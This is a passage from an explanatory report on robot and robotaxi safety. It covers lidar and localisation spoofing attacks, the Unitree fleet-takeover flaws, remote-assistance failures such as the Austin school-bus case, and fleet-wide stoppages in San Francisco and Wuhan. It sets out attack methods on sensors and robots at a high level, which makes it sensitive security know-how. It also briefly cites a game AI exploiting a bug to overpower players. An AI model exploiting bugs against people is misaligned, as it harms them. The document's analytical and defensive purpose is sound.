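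Later attacks are considerably stronger. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack launched from 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. Earlier physical tests used speeds of at most 5 kilometres per hour. The attack hid an object with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away. That is roughly the vehicle's braking distance, so even a short delay after the object reappeared would make a collision hard to avoid.

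A person drove the vehicle in the high-speed test. Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the vehicle then hit a mock car. They limited that test to 5 kilometres per hour and ran it on a private road at night. Newer scanners defeat many older attacks by varying the timing of their pulses or by marking the pulses so that each scanner can recognise its own. But the researchers developed a method that removed at least 96% of the points within a limited field of view despite such marking.

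A car with cameras or radar might still detect the hidden object. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four against systems that combine several sensors. The rest may work on such systems too, but a high success rate against one sensor is weak evidence of that. The survey does not cover end-to-end driving systems.

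Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disrupt tracking by making an object's label change repeatedly, because both Apollo and Autoware use the label when they match new detections to old ones. Uber's software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's tracking history in a similar way, although no one attacked it.

Lidar attacks also threaten robots that locate themselves by matching a laser scan to a map, as many warehouse vehicles do. In experiments on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres with three common localisation methods, which could put a warehouse vehicle in the wrong aisle. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional attacks often fail indoors and in cities, where a scanner has many distinctive shapes to match. It presents an attack that works better in these places, but also shows that a robot can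 detect the attack by comparing its scans with its motion-sensor readings. To avoid detection this way, an attacker would also need to make the motion sensors register the false movement.

Some attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to redirect laser beams, making objects appear or disappear and triggering hazardous driving in Autoware.

### From one robot to a fleet

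Attackers can also exploit the data that robots exchange. In simulations in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data about a neighbouring vehicle made a car brake needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. The paper's own consistency check detected the attack in all 22 runs across its two scenarios. In another simulation, in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), a car reacted to a false message, and its accurate message about its changed movement then influenced a second car. Checking whether each message was true would not have stopped the second message.

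A flaw in shared software can give an attacker far more control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who learned the keys could take full control of any affected robot within wireless range. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the flaw, warned that a compromised robot could then attack others nearby without further human help.

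The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the security group AHA!, the company said in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! found that recent updates had not fixed the flaw covered by its notice.

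Unitree responded better to a separate disclosure in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take full control of the G1 wirelessly. Unitree's cloud service would unlock a robot's key without checking that the requester owned the robot. The company fixed this within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. He called the cooperation close to ideal. The remaining flaws were in the robot's own software and harder to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any software version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

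Laflamme warned that an attacker could replace the image-recognition network of the G1, a robot weighing about 40 kilograms, or disable its collision detection. An intruder with full control therefore does not need to fool a detector. A separate safety scanner would help only if it could cut the motors without relying on the compromised computer.

Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread on only two machines. TechRadar says real spread would depend on how close the robots are, how similar their software is and how quickly owners update them. Suppose each compromised robot comes within range of 20 others before someone isolates it. If 10% of them are vulnerable, it compromises two, which compromise four more, and the attack keeps growing. If updates reduce the vulnerable share to 4%, each robot compromises 0.8 others on average, and the attack ends after about five robots.

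Owners can reduce the risk by turning off Bluetooth and using an isolated Wi-Fi network, but isolation can delay updates. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who write mainly about more general robots, note that a permanent connection for controlling and updating a fleet is a security risk. Without one, staff may have to visit each robot to shut it down or repair it. Shared software can also make many robots fail together by accident, but an attacker can choose when to trigger such a failure.

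### Attacks compared with ordinary failures

Ordinary failures have caused nearly all the recorded harm, including the Uber and Cruise crashes and the suspected false-braking crashes in Hondas. The security company Rescana found no public reports of criminal use of the 2026 Unitree flaws, despite a headline warning of "active exploitation". All the known uses were demonstrations by researchers.

People have interfered with deployed robots without using adversarial examples. According to news reports, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers.

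No reliable count separates attacks on robots from accidents. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight. In two of these, the intent could only be attributed to the AI itself: a video-game AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots reverted each other's edits. People acted maliciously in the other six. None of the eight involved a physical robot. The database covers all kinds of AI and is now old, so the figure of under 10% is not an estimate for robots today.

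Attacks may also be under-recorded. A car that brakes because an attacker sent its laser sensor a false return looks much like one that brakes for a shadow, and investigators may not check for an attack unless they suspect one. But hidden attacks would have to be very common to cause as much harm as ordinary failures, and there is no evidence that they are.

The past rate of attacks is a weaker guide to the future than the past rate of accidents, because attackers respond to opportunity. A flaw shared by a whole fleet becomes more valuable to them as the fleet grows, while a sticker or laser still has to be near its target. Robot makers therefore have good reason to fix network flaws before defending against rare visual tricks, though most of their safety work should still go into preventing ordinary failures.

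## Human supervisors and remote assistance

A person is often the last safeguard when a robot's software fails. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat in Tempe, and Cruise relied on remote contractors in Arizona, who connected after its car had begun to pull over. What these people can do depends on what they see, how much time they have and which controls they can use. The table compares three common arrangements.

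| | Person in or beside the machine | Person watching several machines | Remote agent who answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The surroundings, directly | A map, alerts or several video feeds | Images from one vehicle, with a question |
| Time to act | Often a second or two | Depends on when they next look | Usually several seconds, often with the vehicle stopped |
| What they can change | Steering and brakes, or an emergency stop | Usually the route, or a command to stop | An answer or a suggested path, which the software may reject |

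One person watching several machines is a weak defence against sudden hazards. Suppose a supervisor watches ten pallet vehicles on a screen and looks at each in turn for three seconds. Each vehicle goes unwatched for 27 seconds between looks and can travel about 40 metres in that time. The supervisor will notice a blocked aisle, but will probably miss a worker stepping out from between two racks. Automatic alerts would help only if the software recognised the danger.

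### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gets worse at it, and also has a poorer idea of what the plant is doing when something goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

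People's attention also fades over time. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings describes an experiment in which people drove in a simulator for four hours while her team measured their brain activity. On average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving. Someone who only watches software drive has less to do, so their attention probably fades at least as fast. But brain activity is an indirect measure of attention, and the drop does not show how many hazards a person would miss.

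People also check a machine less when it keeps getting things right, a tendency called automation complacency. If a test car needs correcting once every 10,000 miles and averages 25 miles per hour, its operator will wait 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between corrections. The operator could look at a phone for nearly all of that time without consequences.

Even an attentive operator has less time to react than a driver, because the operator must first see whether the software will act. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck at 30 miles per hour. If its software normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it should start braking about 30 metres from the truck. Until then, the operator has no reason to think anything is wrong. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 13 metres, so the operator has 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to realise that the software has failed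 and press the pedal. A driver who saw the truck from 100 metres away would have more than six seconds to start braking.

### Avride's crashes with operators on board

Avride, which offers robotaxi rides in Dallas through Uber, keeps an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May with *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin among a fleet of about 200 cars. In every crash, the software was driving and an operator was supervising. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

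The agency's review of the videos found cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride recalled the software in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company wrote that sudden sideways movements could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene". If a car is 1 metre from the car beside it and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the operator has one second to prevent a collision. Avride had finished restricting these manoeuvres by 27 April, and a later update added a collision warning for operators.

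Lack of time explains the lane-change crashes better than the crashes with stationary objects, which an attentive person could have seen in advance. The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm Is Being Investigated for Crashes With Safety Drivers* speculated that an operator might not have been paying attention, but neither federal document describes where the operators were looking. They might instead have been watching the road and expecting the car to brake. A warning could help in all of these cases, but only if the software detected the conflict in time.

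The operators may have been useful despite the sixteen crashes, because any crashes they prevented would not appear in crash reports. Avride reviewed its records of near misses and of disengagements, when the automated driving was switched off. But the recall report gives no totals for either, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of dangerous errors the operators caught.

### What remote staff can do

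With remote assistance, the software drives and sends a question to a person when it meets something ambiguous, so nobody has to watch the car continuously. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer or brake them, and that a truck should pull over safely if nobody answers.

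The table draws on the companies' replies and on the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which adds figures from follow-up questions. The delay is the time in milliseconds that a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the agent. It excludes the time the agent needs to think.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | Length of shift |
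|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | No | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | No | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad | 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 | Not given |

Tesla allows remote staff to control a car directly only as a last resort, and the car must be stopped or moving very slowly when they take over. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

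Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. But the delay matters much less when the car is stopped and waiting for an answer. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

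Bainbridge's argument also applies to remote staff. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6% because the cars became better at avoiding them, which leaves staff with whatever the software still cannot handle. But remote staff serve a whole fleet, so unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, they can get regular practice with cases that one driver might meet once in a decade. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). At that mileage, a situation that arises once every 100,000 miles would come up about 40 times a week.

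Remote staff also respond after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it. Cruise's car was following a similar rule when it dragged a pedestrian, so the design's safety depends on whether the software can detect a person under the car.

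### The Austin exchange of 12 January 2026

A wrong answer from a remote agent can undo a correct decision by the software. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

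An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer came, a fourth vehicle passed the bus, from the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, one of them Waymo's, and there was no crash.

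The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo staff who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second would matter little when the car was standing still. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or simply made a mistake. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December, and NHTSA is examining whether that fix worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

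All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is plausible when the advice is a path, because the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, however, the software needed help to interpret the bus's signals, so it had no reliable way to check the answer.

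One answer from a remote agent may not be enough to act on, even if agents are rarely wrong. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. The probability that the signals are active and the agent says "No" is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability that they are inactive and the agent says "No" is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is therefore 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, which is far too high for driving past children.

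Requiring a second agent to agree would cut that to about 0.1% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake. Waymo could also have the car wait until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded back. A needless wait would usually last a minute or so.

### How often cars ask for help

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The number of active cars per agent is probably lower, because some of the fleet is parked, charging or under repair. Waymo withheld its operating ratio as confidential, and none of the other six companies gave the number of staff on duty. An average would also hide surges in requests, such as the one during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped and waited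 for answers.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and Waymo's staffing level is consistent with very different rates. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If each answer takes 30 seconds and agents spend half their time answering, they handle about 700,000 requests a week, or one every 6 miles. If they spend 5% of their time answering, they handle one every 57 miles.

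The only direct figure for how often remote operators intervene is old and second-hand. A letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different kinds of event, so the gap does not prove under-reporting.

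Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests is not material, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to publishing a single total, but Waymo could report answered and unanswered requests separately. It also withheld its incident logs and internal procedures, saying competitors could use them.

### Does remote advice do more good than harm?

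Operators can reasonably argue that remote advice helps in many more situations than it makes worse. Without it, a car that meets a confusing road closure must either proceed despite the uncertainty or stay where it is, perhaps in a traffic lane. Even Markey called remote assistance an important redundancy in a letter to NHTSA, although he warned that it could add risks without proper oversight.

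The companies' safety records give this case some indirect support. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, it had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers the whole system. Such a reduction would be hard to achieve if remote advice often caused serious crashes, but the comparison does not count bad advice that happens to do no damage, such as the Austin answer. Motional was the only company to state that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, and it did not say how many requests that covered.

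To test the claim, researchers would need a record of every answered request: the question sent to the agent, what the agent saw and replied, whether the car followed the advice, and what happened next. Reviewers who did not know the outcome could then judge a random sample of the answers. Much of this data already exists. Waymo logs every interaction and measures its agents on correctness, and Tesla audits a random selection of help requests.

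Researchers would also need to know what the car would have done without the advice. They could estimate this by replaying recorded requests in simulation with the agent's answer removed, then counting how often the car proceeds safely, stays stuck or makes a dangerous move. In Austin, the car had already stopped for the bus, and it might have kept waiting if it had received no answer.

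## Shared failures across a fleet

A fault that one robot would almost never show can turn up every month in a large fleet, because the expected number of events equals the rate per hour multiplied by the fleet's total operating hours. Suppose a robotaxi makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 1 million hours of driving. One car that drives ten hours a day would make it about once in 270 years. A fleet of 3,000 such cars drives 30,000 hours a day and would make it about once every 33 days.

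The robots in a fleet usually run the same software and often depend on the same maps and servers, so one cause can make many of them fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The seven Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026 are an example. Common causes make failures correlated, meaning that when one robot fails, others are more likely to fail at about the same time. A company may then be unable to deal with each failure as it arises.

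One software flaw can affect every vehicle in a fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 cars, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered 672, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212. In all three, the company estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect. Its recalls of May and June 2026 each covered more than 3,700 cars. Recalls for a badly made part, by contrast, often include many vehicles whose part turns out to be sound.

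### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect one component alone, and βλ is the rate of failures that affect every similar component at once. All failures are independent when β is 0, and every failure disables all the components together when β is 1.

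Even a small β can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the pallet vehicle has two identical safety scanners, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. Mechanics check both every 100 hours, so each has about a 1% chance of failing between checks. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail between the same two checks is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If β is 0.1, the chance that a shared cause, such as a faulty update, disables both is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Separate failures of both scanners add slightly less than 1 in 10,000, so the total is about 11 times the figure for independent failures.

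A third identical scanner would hardly help. It would cut the chance of all three failing independently to less than 1 in a million, but the shared cause would still disable all three 1 time in 1,000.

For design errors in software, β can be close to 1. Two copies of a program that receive the same input normally produce the same output, so the second copy offers no protection. In a fleet, β also depends on what triggers the error. A flaw that appears only in one unusual scene will affect few robots at the same moment.

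Average stop rates also hide shared failures. Imagine 3,000 robots that each stop once per 1,000 hours, which gives 3 stops an hour. If the stops are independent, an hour with more than ten of them happens about once every five months. Now let β be 0.1, so that a tenth of each robot's stops have shared causes, and let each shared cause stop the entire fleet. Independent stops fall to 2.7 an hour, and once every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months, all 3,000 robots stop together. Those shared stops add 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 stops an hour, so the average is still 3 and a regulator who compared only the averages could not tell the two fleets apart.

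If the fleet grew from 3,000 robots to 300,000, the independent stops would become more predictable, at about 300 an hour, give or take 17, but the shared cause would still stop every robot at once.

### A queue of stopped robots

Shared stops are especially hard on remote staff because a company plans its staffing around ordinary demand. Suppose the fleet of 3,000 has twenty remote agents, and each stopped robot takes an agent five minutes. Together, the agents can clear 240 robots an hour. The fleet usually has only 3 stops an hour, so the company appears to have 80 times the capacity it needs.

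Then one shared trigger stops 1,000 robots. At 240 robots an hour, clearing them takes about four hours and ten minutes, and the average robot waits more than two hours. To clear them all in 15 minutes, the company would need about 333 agents, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

The real delay could be longer if stopped robots block one another, or much shorter if an agent can answer the same question for every robot at once.

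### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind it in that lane, wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

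Both collisions happened at low relative speed. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

The two collisions were very probably related. Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. At a rate of two such collisions per 10 million miles, the chance of an independent second one within five minutes would have been about 1 in 7,000, even if all 444 cars had been driving at 20 miles per hour. A badly towed truck is also a hazard for human drivers, so some correlation would remain without shared software, but two human drivers would not have shared a built-in prediction error.

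All 444 cars had the flaw, but only two encountered the truck that triggered it. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the triggers affected far more cars at once.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

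Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state, Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

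City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, an average of more than one per car in the San Francisco fleet. Delays also affected the backup for remote assistance, a hotline that police and firefighters use to have a car moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests that had slowed remote assistance, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

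Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. It added that city records could not give a complete picture.

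A shortage of agents may not fully explain the backlog. Waymo later reported having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a request, 70 agents spending 30 seconds on each could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Either the answers took much longer, or fewer agents were available, or the requests reached them inefficiently. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writing that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, which can make delays keep growing. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still cannot move because the car in front of it is waiting for its own answer.

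Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. An earlier suspension would have prevented new trips, but cars already out would still have had to cross dark junctions to park.

Waymo said the confirmation checks it introduced early in its deployment had worked in smaller outages. They became a problem when many more cars needed answers at once. In response, the company developed an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively.

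### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Videos showed cars with hazard lights flashing on major roads and elevated highways. The Standard reported that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

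One passenger, a Mr Lu, was stuck on an elevated road with trucks passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that his emergency button did not connect him to anyone and that the car disconnected his calls for help. After nearly two hours, the car drove to the shoulder. Police and a driver from the company reached him about an hour later. The car was evidently not permanently disabled, but it is unclear from his account whether a connection returned or someone moved it remotely.

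The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause, said they were still investigating, and reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes the finding as a suspected system failure. Neither version identifies which system failed.

Later explanations are more specific but have weaker support. Customer service staff blamed the network when passengers called. An unnamed industry source suggested that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, meaning its remote servers, which triggered the fallback stop. It also reported several rear-end collisions. In August, ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) called the event a cloud system failure, without citing an investigation.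 Baidu had not published the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Lost cloud communication would explain why so many cars stopped at once, and it fits what customer service told passengers. But a faulty update or an oversensitive self-check could have looked the same to onlookers, and each of these causes would need a different fix.

It is also unclear what share of the fleet stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400. If 100 cars stopped, that was under 10% of the fleet by the first count or about 25% by the second. Both figures suggest a cause that affected only some of the cars, such as a fault in one group of servers or one area's connection,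 although cars that were parked at the time may have gone unnoticed.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits. The cars returned about four months later, at first in outlying districts.

### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

A robotaxi that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on can be reasonably safe if other drivers can get around it and someone soon comes to move it. Both are less likely when many cars stop at once. According to an analysis by 36Kr and other Chinese media, reported in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), stopping may be the correct response for one car, but dozens of cars stopping simultaneously endanger traffic across a city.

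The risk of a rear-end collision grows roughly in proportion to the number of stopped cars, but the number of blocked roads can grow much faster. On a road with two lanes in each direction, traffic can pass one stopped car, but not two side by side. Ten stopped cars form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking both lanes of the same road, ten cars block 0.045 roads on average, and a hundred block about five, which is 110 times as many. Recovery crews then have to reach more cars using fewer open roads.

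The event that stops the robots may also create the emergency. The San Francisco outage disrupted mobile networks and filled the streets with traffic just as firefighters needed to get through. An earthquake or flood could do the same on a larger scale.

Warehouses have a smaller version of the problem. Suppose 40 pallet vehicles stop whenever they lose their wireless connection. If one vehicle loses its connection, it blocks one aisle and workers can use another. If a fire disables the network, all 40 stop, and some may block the aisles that workers need to escape.

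Smith argues for a minimum standard under which a car waiting for help in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, has not reached a minimal risk condition. This would push companies to build cars that can at least leave the lane without help. Many cars could still fail at once, though, and a hundred cars looking for somewhere to pull over can also get in one another's way.

### One fix for every machine

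Shared software also lets a company correct an error in every car. Waymo began installing a fix for the towed-truck error nine days after the Phoenix collisions, and all 444 cars had it by 12 January 2024, 32 days after the collisions. A human driver may learn from hitting a badly towed truck, but that experience doesn't teach the other drivers in Phoenix.

Fixing a shared flaw across a whole fleet can prevent many crashes. Suppose a flaw causes one crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about what Waymo's does, would have its first crash from the flaw after two and a half weeks on average. If the company then took 32 days to update every car, it would expect about two more crashes from the flaw, then none. Without the fix, the flaw would cause about 21 crashes a year. The fleet's high mileage helps reveal the flaw early, since a single car could drive for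 more than a century before crashing because of it.

This assumes that engineers can find the cause and that the fix works. Waymo's school-bus recall did not prevent the Austin incident a month later, although a remote agent's wrong answer contributed to it. Updates can also spread new faults across the fleet, such as the one behind Cruise's bus crash.

### Staged rollout

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and watching them before updating the rest. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. If 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week tries a new release for a week, those cars cover 200,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every 20,000 miles would appear about ten times in that trial, but one that occurs once every 10 million miles would have only a 2% chance of appearing. After the full release, the rarer fault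 would appear within a few weeks.

Cruise's experience suggests that a short trial might catch few faults. Its faulty release ran for ten weeks on up to 300 cars before the one collision that Cruise linked to it. At the same rate, a trial on 30 cars would have taken about 100 weeks to produce one such crash. Engineers might have found the fault sooner by looking for near misses, or by replaying recorded bus encounters with the new software.

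Waymo's towed-truck fix took 23 days to reach every car. That pace fits a staged rollout, but Waymo did not describe any stages or report whether the first updated cars had problems, so the case is weak evidence that staging works. When the update is a safety fix, a slow rollout also leaves cars with a known flaw for longer. If Waymo updated its 444 cars at a steady rate, they had the flaw for a combined total of about 5,100 days during the rollout.

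Releasing an update to a few machines first cannot reveal a problem that occurs only when many machines act together. In San Francisco, remote staff would have promptly answered a few dozen cars requesting confirmation at traffic lights that had lost power. A company could test for such failures by sending its remote staff 1,000 simulated requests at once, or by disconnecting a whole depot of cars on a closed site. If the cloud explanation for Wuhan is right, updating the cars in stages would not have prevented the stoppage, but dividing them among separate servers might have limited it.

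### Different software in the same fleet

A company could also run two different driving systems, so that a flaw in one would affect only half its cars. In the beta-factor model, this is an attempt to reduce β.

People who work separately can still make related mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), describes the best-known experiment on this. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

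Learned components show a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, and each copy misclassified about 80% of pixelated images. Any two networks with that error rate, however different, must both be wrong on at least 60% of the images. Different training data or a different kind of sensor would probably reduce the overlap more than a new seed does, but this experiment tested neither.

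Diversity also reduces the benefit of a shared fix. With two driving systems, each covers half the miles, so rare faults in either take twice as long to appear, and engineers have to test and repair both. The two systems can still stop together if they rely on the same mobile network or remote staff.

A city with several robotaxi companies gets some diversity at no extra cost to them. After the Wuhan stoppage, Apollo Go's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). But they said this four weeks after the stoppage, and the four cities Pony AI named did not include Wuhan, so their cars may never have faced whatever stopped Apollo Go's.

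## How much testing can show that a robot is safe

A large fleet exposes rare faults within weeks, but a company has to decide whether its robots are safe before it has a large fleet. It can estimate a failure rate by running some robots, counting the failures and dividing by the miles or hours. This works for common failures such as dented bumpers, but measuring the rate of deaths this way takes more testing than most companies could do before launch.

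### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a robotaxi is involved in deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). A company with no deaths can rule out any rate at which its clean record would have been very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below λ once

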